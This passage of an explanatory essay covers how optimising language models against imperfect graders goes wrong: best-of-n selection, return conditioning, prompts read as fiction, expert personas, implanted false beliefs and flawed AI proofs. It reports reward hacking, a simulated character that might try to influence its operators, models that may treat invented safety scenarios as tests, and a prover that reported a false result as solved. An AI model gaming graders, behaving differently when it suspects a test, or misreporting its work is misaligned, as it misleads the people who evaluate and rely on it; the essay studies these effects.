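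These results suggest that errors are light-tailed but don't establish it. The researchers measured the distribution of scores but could not separate quality from error, and they could search only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Light tails also guarantee improvement only if error is independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it is. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that optimising a language model's outputs for a reward model's score first improved their true quality and then reduced it. If errors are light-tailed, the most likely explanation for the decline is that the outputs with the largest errors also tend to be bad ones.

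### The cost of best-of-n

Askers rarely set a fixed bar. A common alternative is best-of-n, which means drawing n samples from a model and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Its strength can be compared with that of an exact condition by means of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution P has moved from a base distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

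Conditioning a model exactly on C multiplies the probability of every output that meets C by 1/P(C). The KL divergence of the conditioned distribution from the original therefore equals the surprisal of C, which is 10 bits when C is a score in the top 1 in 1,024.

For best-of-n, replace each score with its rank u, the fraction of outputs that score lower. If there are no ties, the rank of a single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the same simplification. The highest of n ranks has probability density nuⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single sample. The KL divergence is therefore the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹), which is log n plus n − 1 times the average of log u. For the highest of n ranks, the average of log u is −1/n, so the result is

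log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, this formula gives the KL divergence in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. The divergence is 2.6 bits for best-of-16, 7.6 for best-of-512 and 8.6 for best-of-1,024, which is somewhat less than for an exact condition on the top 1 in 1,024. Once n is large, each doubling of n adds about one bit. The formula overstates the divergence when a model often repeats itself. If a model always gives the same answer, the divergence is zero however many samples we draw.

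KL divergence measures how much a procedure changes the outputs, but not whether it improves them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that earlier analyses of the trade-off between score and KL divergence guarantee nothing about actual performance when the reward model differs from the true reward.

A low KL divergence doesn't guarantee that a high score reflects real quality, either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores have a heavy tail, a model can achieve any average score while staying as close as we like to the base distribution. Suppose again that the chance of a score above x is 1/x², so the chance of a score above a million is one in a trillion. A model that produces such scores once in 100,000 outputs, and is otherwise unchanged, raises its average score by about 20 points with a KL divergence of roughly 0.0002 bits. This matters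 because developers commonly limit the KL divergence as a safeguard when they train a model on a reward model's scores.

### Experiments with more samples

Best-of-n suffers from what economists call the winner's curse. The highest-scoring sample has usually benefited from a scoring error, just as the highest bidder in an auction has usually overestimated the item's value. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the average true quality of the selected output rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once. They call their theorem the inevitability of reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the grader), but it doesn't imply that quality must decline. It does imply that once quality has risen and then started to fall, drawing more samples won't reverse the decline.

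In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested best-of-n with up to 512 samples from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. They used an OpenAssistant reward model to pick the best answer to each question, then checked whether it was correct. The questions came from GSM8K (primary-school arithmetic), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks). The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of samples and the accuracy at 512.

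| Test | Highest accuracy | Accuracy with 512 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

On BigBench-Hard, less than 8 bits of selection eliminated nine-tenths of the correct answers. The loss came from how answers were selected, not from the samples. When the researchers instead chose the answer that looked most typical of the model's ordinary output, accuracy with 512 samples was 22.1%. On GSM8K, the only test for which the researchers report results from several reward models, accuracy also rose and then fell with two other small reward models.

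In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The problem asks for the difference between Raymond and David, which is 100 pounds. The answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 worked through four numbered steps, but the third took half of David's amount instead of half of Sarah's, and the answer came to 50. It also ignored the required format. For another problem, a short, correct answer in the right format ranked 976th. Yu and colleagues conclude that the reward model rewarded length and detail as if they were quality. Such an error is systematic, and a larger sample provides more opportunities to find a long, detailed and wrong answer.

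The experiment used a small model and small reward models, so the decline might start later, or be smaller, with better ones. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue that the right amount of selection also varies from prompt to prompt. They use "heavy tail" differently from Kwa and colleagues, to describe prompts on which many outputs score close to the maximum. In their model, scores range from 0 to 1, and the chance of scoring within u of the maximum is u raised to the power 1/κ, where κ measures how heavy the tail is. If κ is 5, about 40% of outputs score within 0.01 of the maximum, and if κ is 0.5, only 1 in 10,000 do. They find that taking the top-scoring output works well when high scores are rare. When high scores are common, they favour a more cautious rule, because errors in the score can easily outweigh the real differences between the leading candidates.

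### Lucky results

In the examples so far, the score was wrong because the grader misjudged the text. A correctly recorded result can also be a poor guide to skill if the person or program that achieved it was lucky. AI researchers have studied this problem in agents that learn from records of past behaviour. Each record, or trajectory, contains the situations an agent met, the actions it took and the rewards it received. The total reward is called the return.

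A return-conditioned agent, such as the Decision Transformer of 2021, learns to predict the next action in trajectories that ended with a given return. To use it, someone specifies a high return and has the agent take the actions it predicts. This is like asking a language model for an excellent text, and it has the same weakness, because the agent imitates whatever usually preceded a high return.

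Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrate the weakness with a gambling task that has three possible actions. One always earns a reward of 1. The other two are bets that lose on average, and one of these sometimes pays exactly 1 but has an average return of −2.5. The training data come from a policy that chooses each action a third of the time. Among the trajectories with a return of 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took the bet. (The bet must therefore pay 1 half the time, and lose an average of 6 otherwise.) An agent that imitates these trajectories takes the bet a third of the time, and its average return is

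−2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 ≈ −0.17

although it could have had 1 every time. More data wouldn't help, because the agent has learned the proportions correctly. The difficulty is that selecting trajectories by their return selects the favourable outcomes of the bet along with the decision to make it. The agent can repeat the decision, but not the outcome.

The researchers prove that this kind of agent can reliably achieve a goal only if selecting the trajectories that reached the goal leaves the behaviour of the environment unchanged. In the gambling task it doesn't, since the bet always wins in the selected trajectories. Their method, ESPER, replaces the return with a quantity that luck doesn't affect, in three stages:

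1. A neural network sorts the trajectories into clusters. It learns to choose clusters that reveal which actions the agent took, but that don't help a second network to predict how the environment responded.
2. The program calculates the average return in each cluster.
3. An agent learns to predict actions from the current situation and the average return of the cluster, instead of the return of the individual trajectory.

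In the gambling task, each cluster might contain all the trajectories with the same action. The bet that sometimes pays 1 would then have the label −2.5 whether it won or lost, and a request for 1 would produce only the safe action.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with return conditioning on this task and two games. One was Connect Four against an opponent who has a 20% chance of failing to play in the rightmost column. The other was a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048 that gives a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. They also tested Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), an established method that estimates the value of each action. The highest possible average return is 1 on every task.

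| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

These are each method's best results, averaged over three training runs. The paper is inconsistent about Connect Four, since its text puts return conditioning at no more than 0.2, equivalent to winning 60% of games, but ESPER is well ahead on either figure. In the game 2048, increasing the training data from 5% of the 5 million recorded steps to all of them did not improve return conditioning's results. However, ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its results can vary with the training settings because its two networks train against each other.

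### A guarantee for exact conditioning

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. If every trajectory either succeeds or fails, and an agent exactly imitates the actions in the successful ones, its success rate cannot fall.

For a single decision the proof takes a few lines. Suppose the original agent chooses action a with probability π(a), and that a succeeds with probability q(a). The overall success rate is ρ = Σ π(a)q(a). By Bayes' rule, an agent that imitates the successes chooses a with probability π(a)q(a)/ρ, and so it succeeds at the rate

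Σ π(a)q(a)² / ρ

The average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so this is at least ρ²/ρ, which is ρ. As a fraction of ρ, the improvement equals the variance of q divided by ρ², a quantity Russo calls action-influence. It is large when the choice of action greatly affects the chance of success, and zero when the choice has no effect. He extends the guarantee to tasks with many steps, including those in which the environment behaves randomly.

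The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. In Russo's example, an agent picks at random between two slot-machine arms that pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, so it succeeds half the time. If it then imitates its successes, it chooses the better arm with probability 0.505, and its success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the improvement available from always choosing the better arm. Each repetition on fresh data multiplies the odds in favour of the better arm by only 1.02, so the agent would need about 230 rounds to choose it 99% of the time.

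This failure is easy to detect. Russo proves that the relative improvement from choosing differently at any step of a task equals the change in the agent's choice probabilities at that step, measured by the chi-squared divergence (the average squared relative change). Developers can therefore tell that an agent has barely improved by comparing its choice probabilities with the original's, without testing it again.

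### Why the two results are compatible

Both results hold in the gambling task. If success means a return of exactly 1, the random policy that produced the data succeeds half the time and the agent that imitates its successes succeeds five times in six, an increase that Russo's theorem requires. But Paster and colleagues judge the agent by its average return, in which one large loss outweighs several wins. By that standard the agent still does better than the random policy, whose average return is below −0.5, but much worse than the safe action. A particular return, or a return above some threshold, is a proxy for the average return, and the theorem does not guarantee a better average return when the agent is conditioned on a proxy.

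Russo illustrates this with 100 slot-machine arms that pay between 0 and 1. One reliably pays around 0.9. The other 99 pay 0.5 on average, but often pay close to 0 or 1. The original agent chooses among the arms at random. For simplicity, the figures below use the same distribution of payments for all 99 ordinary arms, taken from the middle of Russo's range.

| Trajectories imitated | Chance that the best arm qualifies | Chance that an ordinary arm qualifies | Average payment afterwards |
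|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.504 |
| Payment above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 0.512 |
| Payment above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.501 |

The moderate threshold improves the agent because the best arm nearly always exceeds it. The extreme threshold makes the agent worse because the best arm hardly ever yields more than 0.99, while the erratic arms sometimes do. As with heavy-tailed error, a high enough threshold favours the source that produces extreme results most often, which may not be the one with the best average.

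Russo also describes a way to condition on returns that avoids the problem. It rescales the returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each trajectory a success with a probability equal to its return. The success rate then equals the average return, so the guarantee applies to it too. In the example with 100 arms, this method raises the average payment to 0.507. The moderate threshold raises it more, but this method can never make the agent worse.

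When a language model only writes a text, its environment contains no luck of this kind, because each token it chooses is added to the text and nothing else happens. A text that met the condition once will meet it again under the same test, so a model that exactly imitates its successful texts will succeed as often as the sample it imitates. The example of the gambling agent therefore doesn't apply directly to requests for a proof or an essay.

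Chance can still enter through the grading. If a grader gives the same text different marks on different occasions, some texts pass because they were marked generously, and on average they will score lower the second time. Marking each text several times reduces this error, but it wouldn't have helped with the laundry problem, where the reward model gave longer texts higher scores every time. Luck in the environment also matters again when a language model acts as an agent, for example by negotiating with a person. A recorded negotiation may have succeeded because the other person was unusually agreeable, and a model that imitates the record may not meet someone like that.

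## Fiction, parody and the belief that it is only a test

Suppose a user wants a language model to write down everything there is to know about aligning AI systems, and gives it the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)". Hubinger and colleagues, who made up this example, point out that it would also be a great title for an April Fools' Day post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. A model given only the title has to predict whether a serious textbook or a spoof follows.

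The title suits a spoof because exaggeration costs a humorist nothing. A serious author can write the definitive textbook only if the field has definitive answers, and can print endorsements only if experts have given them. The author of a spoof can claim both, and has a reason to, since the joke depends on it. Suppose that only one real textbook in a thousand could make some impressive claim, but one spoof in ten would make it. Adding that claim to the prompt then multiplies the odds of a spoof against a real textbook by a hundred. A user who piles up superlatives in the hope of better work may therefore make a joke more likely. (Details that a humorist wouldn't trouble to fake, such as technical reviews on other websites, have the opposite effect.)

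Serious fiction has the same advantage. A novel about a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture can describe the blackboard, the prize and the jealous colleagues without including the proof. A model that continues such a novel well will also leave out the proof, or write a few lines that only sound like one.

### Requests that only the future could meet

The problem is worse when a genuine version of the requested text can't exist yet. A user might ask for a 2030 post from the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research. The model could forecast what researchers will have discovered by then. It could also predict a text that exists today and claims to come from 2030, and most such texts are fiction.

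Hubinger and colleagues are unsure which of these a model would do. All its training data come from the past, so the model might give a higher probability to somebody having written the text now than to the data containing a text from the future. But the data also include articles from many different years, so a model might equally predict that the collection will continue into later years. The researchers' best guess in 2023 was that the models of the time mostly described an altered present. GPT-3.5 tended to write as somebody living today, and used "today" to mean the actual present, even when they explicitly told it to do otherwise.

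The test in which an earlier version of GPT-3.5 judged newspaper excerpts also provides some evidence. The model often rejected articles dated after 2022, although it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates and nothing obvious in the text tied them to a particular year. But the pattern was erratic. The model could reject an article dated 2050 and accept it when the date was 2100, which makes little sense if it was tracking how plausible each date was. Hubinger and colleagues say only that they "weakly believe" GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction.

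If a model predicts only the present, a user can get from it only what somebody could plausibly write now. The model might be able to do much better work, but a prompt would not elicit it, because no author living today would be a likely source.

More encouragingly, a model might also treat an extraordinary result with today's date as a text from a world like ours where research is further along. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this possibility limits how strange a model's predictions can become. If the more advanced world has a one-in-a-million probability, and its researchers would readily write the text, then a one-in-a-trillion explanation can't account for much of what the model predicts. A parody is far more probable than one in a trillion, so this limit offers no protection against parodies.

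### Prompts, film scenes and simulations

A text that describes unlikely events may also be a prompt that somebody wrote to test a model. Prompts and their answers are now common on the internet, so a model's training data is likely to include examples. If the events are improbable enough, the most likely explanation for the text is that a user invented them to see what the model would predict.

A model that continues a text on this basis might write more of the prompt, giving the user further instructions about what the proof should contain instead of the proof itself. Something similar happens with base models, which developers have trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. In his talk *State of GPT*, Andrej Karpathy (2023) notes that a base model often responds to a question with more questions. The model may not have identified the question as a prompt, since lists of questions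 are common in ordinary documents, but the result is just as useless to the person asking.

Hubinger and colleagues doubt that the problem can be solved by disguising the prompt so well that the model can't distinguish it from a real document, because some things are much easier to check than to make. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors are extremely hard to find but easy to check. A user imitating a newspaper from a future in which somebody has found the factors can't include them, though the real newspaper could. The user could leave them out and let the model fill the gap, but a document that lacks exactly the details that are hard to fake may look suspicious.

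They think a more promising approach is to accept that a model can recognise a prompt and aim for one that still predicts what would follow if the text were real. They expected AI companies to work on this because nobody would pay for a model that only makes prompts longer. Even a model that predicts in the intended way could go wrong if the most probable place for such a text to appear on the internet is a collection of prompts.

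Safety tests have the same difficulty. An evaluator who wants to know how a model would behave in an emergency usually has to invent one. If the model treats the emergency as invented, the evaluator learns how it behaves in tests, but it might behave differently in a real emergency.

Contradictions can also point to fiction. Hubinger and colleagues describe conditioning a model on a video that subtly violates the laws of physics. The model might treat the video as a scene from an animated film and predict the rest of the film. A user could have a second AI system produce a more consistent video, but the model might then identify the video as AI-generated and predict that system's output. Hubinger and colleagues propose supplying no video or picture. For instance, the user could condition on a classifier detecting a dog in a picture, which leaves the model free to predict any picture of a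 dog that is consistent with everything else.

In the paper's last example, a company has a model write an interview with Bill Gates and uses the answers to make business decisions. The questions might become so peculiar that the portrayed Gates works out what they are for and concludes that he is in a simulation. The belief alone is harmless, since some real people hold it and a model can portray them accurately. But the real Gates has no such evidence, so once the character starts to act on the belief, perhaps by trying to influence the people running the model, his answers no longer predict what Gates would have said.

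A model could avoid this by writing characters who never notice anything odd. Hubinger and colleagues think this might make the characters less accurate in other ways, and they suggest asking questions that the person could plausibly face in real life. They present all of these cases as possibilities that follow from treating a model as a predictor, and they report no experiments on film scenes or on characters who discover they are simulated.

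### Asking for an IQ of 400

People often ask for good work by giving the model a role, or persona, such as a leading expert on the subject. In his talk, Karpathy explained that this might help because the training data for a physics question could include both a student's wrong solution and an expert's correct one, and a model that imitates its data will produce some of each. He wrote on his slide, "You want to succeed, and you should ask for it", and recommended phrases such as "Pretend you have IQ 120".

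He then warned against asking for too high an IQ. A request for 400, he said, might take the model outside its data or, worse, into the science fiction in its data, so that it would start to play a science-fiction role. He suggested that there is a right amount of IQ to ask for. The slide mentions only 120. He made the warning as an aside, which made the audience laugh, and cited no experiment to support it.

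A simple calculation shows that the reasoning behind it is sound. We can treat IQ scores as normally distributed, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Suppose that 1% of the texts that state somebody's IQ are fiction, and that fictional characters' IQs follow the made-up distribution in the third column.

| IQ of at least | Real people | Fictional characters | Share of matching texts that are fiction | Surprisal |
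|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 9% | 50% | 5% | 3.4 bits |
| 145 | 0.1% | 20% | 60% | 8.2 bits |
| 160 | 0.003% | 10% | 97% | 9.9 bits |
| 400 | effectively 0 | 1% | effectively 100% | 13.3 bits |

Asking for an IQ of 120 removes most of the mediocre authors and brings in little fiction. The crossover to fiction comes somewhere between 120 and 145. By 160, almost every matching text is fiction, although thousands of real people have IQs that high. An IQ of 400 is 20 standard deviations above the average, a surprisal of about 294 bits for a real person. But the condition as a whole has a surprisal of only 13.3 bits, because a novelist can just write the number down. The model could easily match the request with a text written by somebody of ordinary intelligence imagining a genius.

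Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of personas in *Principled Personas*. They first reviewed 21 earlier papers that had used personas to improve performance. Fifteen had tested only OpenAI's models, and some had never run the model without a persona for comparison. They then tested nine models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 27 tasks, with a total of 21,575 questions on factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics that a program could grade.

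Expert personas improved performance or caused no significant change in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The best results came from Llama-3.1-70B with personas that were experts in each question's general area, such as ancient history. These personas significantly improved its performance in 37% of tasks and never significantly reduced it. With Gemma-2-27B, personas with very narrow expertise reduced performance in 22% of tasks and improved it in half as many.

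The researchers also varied the level of the persona. The education personas had six levels, from uneducated to graduate. The specialist personas had three, for example an expert in history, then in ancient history, then in Minoan civilization. On average, accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points with each level of education and 0.8 with each level of specialization. These effects are small, and for most individual tasks the level of specialization made no significant difference. The graduate persona did not fit the general pattern of improvement with education.

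These results don't test Karpathy's warning, because none of the personas was extreme. Graduates and specialists in Minoan civilization exist, and they write a good deal of the text that a model learns from. The specialists do provide some relevant evidence, since there are far fewer experts on Minoan civilization than on history and the narrower persona still did slightly better on average. Rarity alone is apparently not enough to push a model into fiction. (Another model chose the specialist to suit each question, so the persona may also have helped by hinting at the topic.)

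A study that did include an IQ of 400 would need careful controls. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave models personas with irrelevant details, such as the name Gustavo or a favourite colour, and performance sometimes fell by almost 30 percentage points. That figure is for the worst of twelve names or six colours, so chance would account for part of it, but irrelevant details also reduced performance significantly on average. If a model did badly with an IQ of 400, the cause might be the influence of science fiction or the kind of disruption that a favourite colour can produce. Telling models to ignore irrelevant attributes reduced the problem only in the two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

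The questions would also have to change. In this study, a program extracted the answer from each response and compared it with the correct one, so a model could have answered in the voice of a superintelligent alien and still received full marks for choosing the right option. Karpathy's warning matters most for open-ended work such as an essay or a research proposal, which the study left out because it is harder to grade.

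### Disbelief and parody

A model can reject an unlikely premise without writing fiction. When GPT-3.5 continued the heading about a full solution to the alignment problem, it wrote in earnest that no single solution exists, so the user could see that it had not accepted the premise. In a parody, the model writes as if the premise were true, in a text that nobody should take seriously, and a user who misses the joke may not notice that anything is wrong. A model can also write in earnest as if a premise were true and still identify it as false when asked.

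Disbelief is easier to measure than parody, because a researcher can check whether a model's answers agree with a particular false statement. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* for 24 false statements of varying plausibility, which they sorted into four classes.

| Class | Example | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
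| Event before the training data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | News reports, but not general knowledge |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers tried three ways to make Llama 3.3 70B accept each statement. First, they had Claude write 20 persuasive versions of a system prompt containing the statement and used the most effective one. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a chat model receives before a conversation. Second, they used AlphaEdit, which directly alters the parts of a model that store a particular fact. Third, they trained the model further on a mix of 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook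 pages, that treated the statement as true.

To find out how far a model had accepted a statement, the researchers asked about its indirect consequences as well as the statement itself. For the false statement that cakes should be baked at 450°F (350°F is normal), for example, they had the model write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The system prompt and the invented documents both influenced these indirect answers, while AlphaEdit did badly throughout. Even with the first two methods, egregiously false statements often didn't affect practical tasks.

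The two successful methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the model. In one test, they told it that its training had included something false and to "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". In another, a second model argued against the statement for four turns. Models given only a system prompt often abandoned the statement. Models trained on the invented documents mostly kept to it and sometimes tried to convince the other side, though they were less reliable when the statement was egregious.

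A prompt can thus get a model to act on a premise without making it treat the premise as true in other circumstances. If someone tries to improve a model's work by declaring in the prompt that the text is a breakthrough, the model may write as if that were true, much as an actor would, and still call it false when asked to look for errors.

Training did not entirely remove this gap. The model that had learned the inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when researchers showed it a text that asserted the law and asked what was wrong. Someone who looked only at its physics solutions would conclude that it had fully accepted the law.

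### How implausible is too implausible

Slocum and colleagues also looked for a measure of plausibility that would predict which statements a model would accept. They first had the original model rate each statement from 1 (impossible) to 10 (true). The ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with how the trained models answered ordinary questions, but strongly (0.73) with the results when the researchers asked a model to find what was false in a text.

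They then gave the original model multiple-choice questions about each statement, and recorded the probability it assigned to the answer that agreed with the falsehood. This probability, which is close to a measure of the statement's surprisal, predicted acceptance more consistently, with values between 0.57 and 0.64 on four of the five tests and 0.39 on the other. The paper calls all these figures correlations in one place and squared correlations in another. Prior plausibility would account for about 40% of the variation between statements if 0.63 is a correlation, and 63% if it is a squared correlation.

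Whether models accepted a statement depended on both how plausible it was and how much evidence they received, so there was no fixed level of implausibility at which they stopped accepting statements. Models typically accepted a statement after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and acceptance of egregious statements kept rising with more documents. For one egregious statement, acceptance fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers trained the model repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of on 40,000 different ones. Repetition only slightly reduced acceptance of more plausible statements. These results broadly fit the probability theory, in which a less probable claim needs more evidence to reach its crossover point, and repeated testimony counts for less than new testimony.

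The quality of the evidence had less effect than the theory would predict. The researchers rewrote the documents to feature well-known, credible people and institutions, fictional ones, or none at all, and acceptance did not change. Removing obvious signs of fakery, such as a placeholder in place of a name, also mattered much less than making the documents consistent and direct. Unlike a careful human reader, the models gave no more weight to a statement from a famous university than to one from an institution that doesn't exist, at least in this form of training.

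This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models sort text into fact and fiction by its credibility. But the experiment changed what models learned from their training data, whereas a user writing a prompt is trying to influence which already learned patterns a model follows. ARC's name changed GPT-3.5's continuation in the second way.

Longer reasoning did not help models detect the false statements either. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before it answers, on six of these statements and had it look for contradictions for up to about 1,200 tokens. None of their four ways of extending the reasoning consistently reduced its acceptance of the false statements. The model rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning, whether true or false. In one example, it noted that the common advice is to bake cakes at 350°F but still settled on 450°F.

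### Traces of disbelief inside a model

A model's answers may not reveal whether it treats a statement as true, so Slocum and colleagues also examined its internal activity. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that sort statements into true or false based on the numbers a model computes while reading them. They trained a first set of probes on general knowledge and applied them to the implanted statements. For most statements, the probes classified the falsehood as true and the real fact as false, whether the falsehood came from a system prompt or from training. Egregious statements were the main exception.

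A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers had trained on 20 false and 20 true statements together. They trained new probes to separate the false statements from true ones, and tested each probe on a subject it had not seen. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, but failed on all the statements about events after the training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events. This method could not distinguish the most plausible falsehoods from genuine knowledge.

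The researchers found that one of these probes relied on signs of a hypothetical scenario to classify a statement as false, and on signs of normality to classify it as true. Models may therefore store an implausible statement somewhat as they would a supposition, as we would expect from the comparison with fiction. But the invented documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe could have been responding to that difference in style. Slocum and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can represent two statements differently without disbelieving either.

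### True events that look invented

The same reasoning can lead a model to reject the truth. Slocum and colleagues took real, newsworthy events from after the training data ended, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and wrote false versions in which they had not happened. The real events tended to be surprising, so the false versions seemed more plausible. In about half of cases, Llama gave no answer and said that the event was too recent for it to know about. When it did answer, it often agreed with the false version, even without any special training.

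Llama's error was reasonable, because most governments in power at the end of one year are still in power at the end of the next. A model with no later information should therefore predict that a given regime has survived. Educated people made a similar error when they dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky. However, the researchers only asked the model about these events, whereas a user who shows it a news report gives it evidence. Whether that evidence should be enough to change its answer depends on how often such reports are false.

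A model reading a prompt has reason to be more suspicious than a person reading a newspaper. Suppose an event has a prior probability of one in a thousand, and a reliable newspaper would report it falsely with a probability of one in 100,000. By the version of Hume's rule given earlier, the odds are about a hundred to one that the newspaper's report is true. If the same report appears in a prompt, and the chance that a user would invent it as a test, a game or a story is one in a hundred, the odds are ten to one that the event never happened.

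This also creates a difficulty for anyone who tests models with invented emergencies. A more dramatic scenario puts more pressure on a model, but it is also less likely to occur in reality and no harder to make up. It is therefore more likely to be a test, and a model that weighs the odds correctly has more reason to treat it as one.

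## Proofs that look right and are wrong

Failed proofs written in earnest are much more common than the parodies that mathematicians write. The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger kept a list of papers that claim to settle whether P equals NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. *The P-versus-NP page* lists 116 attempts from 1986 to 2016, of which 61 claim that P equals NP and 49 that it doesn't. At least 49 of the papers must be wrong, whatever the answer is, and experts have accepted none of them. Woeginger also linked to a parody of a typical online discussion of such proofs, and to another computer scientist's reasons for refusing to proofread them.

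Errors are rarer in ordinary published mathematics, but they do occur. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated theorems from 50 papers in a leading journal into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They had language models look for mistakes in the translations, then reviewed the results themselves. In seven of the papers, the theorem was false as printed because the author had left out an assumption. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, unlike the errors in the papers on Woeginger's list.

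How likely a proof is to be wrong, before anyone checks it, depends heavily on the kind of document it appears in. A model that imitates human writing should usually prove a textbook theorem correctly, because most texts that prove one are correct, whereas most that claim to prove a famous conjecture are not.

### One bad step

A single wrong step can invalidate a proof even if every other step is right. If a proof has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole proof has only a 37% chance of being right. More than half of the wrong proofs contain exactly one wrong step, and a reader who checks ten steps of such a proof at random has a 90% chance of missing the error.

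In a real proof, some steps are harder than others. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing down the idea that the hardest step needs, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of writing instead that the step follows from standard arguments. If the two proofs are otherwise identical, the model is 10,000 times as likely to write the wrong one.

For *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), experts refereed AI solutions to unpublished research problems. They repeatedly complained that the solutions covered the routine parts in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest steps. Some solutions attributed a crucial point to "standard arguments", and others cited papers that didn't contain the result. A reader who judges such a proof by how careful it is overall will therefore trust it too much.

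Such errors are also hard for other models to find. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) compared AI checkers with these referees' reports, leaving out one system whose proofs contained too many errors. A model that only read each proof found 54% of the errors the referees had identified, while a method that first rewrote the proof in a more structured form found 66%. About a quarter of the errors each method reported did not match any the referees had found.

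A panel of checkers can also look more convincing than it is. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes an AI prover that reported a problem solved with the value 3/5 and labeled a known bound of 2/3 as loose. Both claims were wrong. Three models were supposed to check the proof, and the system recorded three rejections. Two of the models had raised real mathematical objections, but the third rejection was a crash that the system had miscounted.

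### Why models guess

A model that can't prove a theorem could say so, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and grading both discourage such admissions. A model trained to predict text will produce some false statements if it can't distinguish them from true ones, and most tests penalise it for admitting uncertainty.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a correct answer earns one mark, while a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing. An attempt with probability p of being right earns p marks on average, so it is always better than a blank. If a wrong answer costs c marks, the average becomes

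p − c(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one mark, a model should answer only if it has more than an even chance of being right. With a penalty of nine marks, it should be more than 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding a few separate tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in all the others.

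Their argument is about false statements in general, but it applies especially to proofs. A blank page is usually useless to someone who asks for a proof, and contest graders often give marks for partial progress. A stricter grader makes a bluff less likely to succeed, but without a penalty, the model still loses nothing by bluffing.

### Contest problems and false theorems

In easy proofs, a model's error seems to be an accident that a second attempt will usually correct. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared a model's proofs with those in T. L. Heath's edition of Euclid. An AI judge marked 29 proofs as wrong across three runs, and two experts confirmed 26 of these. The other three were correct, but the judge had faulted them for omitting a case that the statement didn't require. When the model tried again, it fixed all 26.

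*Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 reasoning models on writing full proofs for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the country's best school students. Human experts graded the proofs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about a quarter of the marks, and most of the others earned less than 5%. Reasoning models in early 2025 were already doing very well in contests that ask only for a final number, but such contests can't distinguish a sound argument from a poor one that happens to end in the right number.

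This result was soon out of date. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, scoring 35 out of 42. Former medallists graded its proofs. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, which the organisers certified. The earlier result came from different models and a different contest, so the comparison doesn't measure the progress of any one system, but it shows how quickly a figure for the share of wrong proofs can change.

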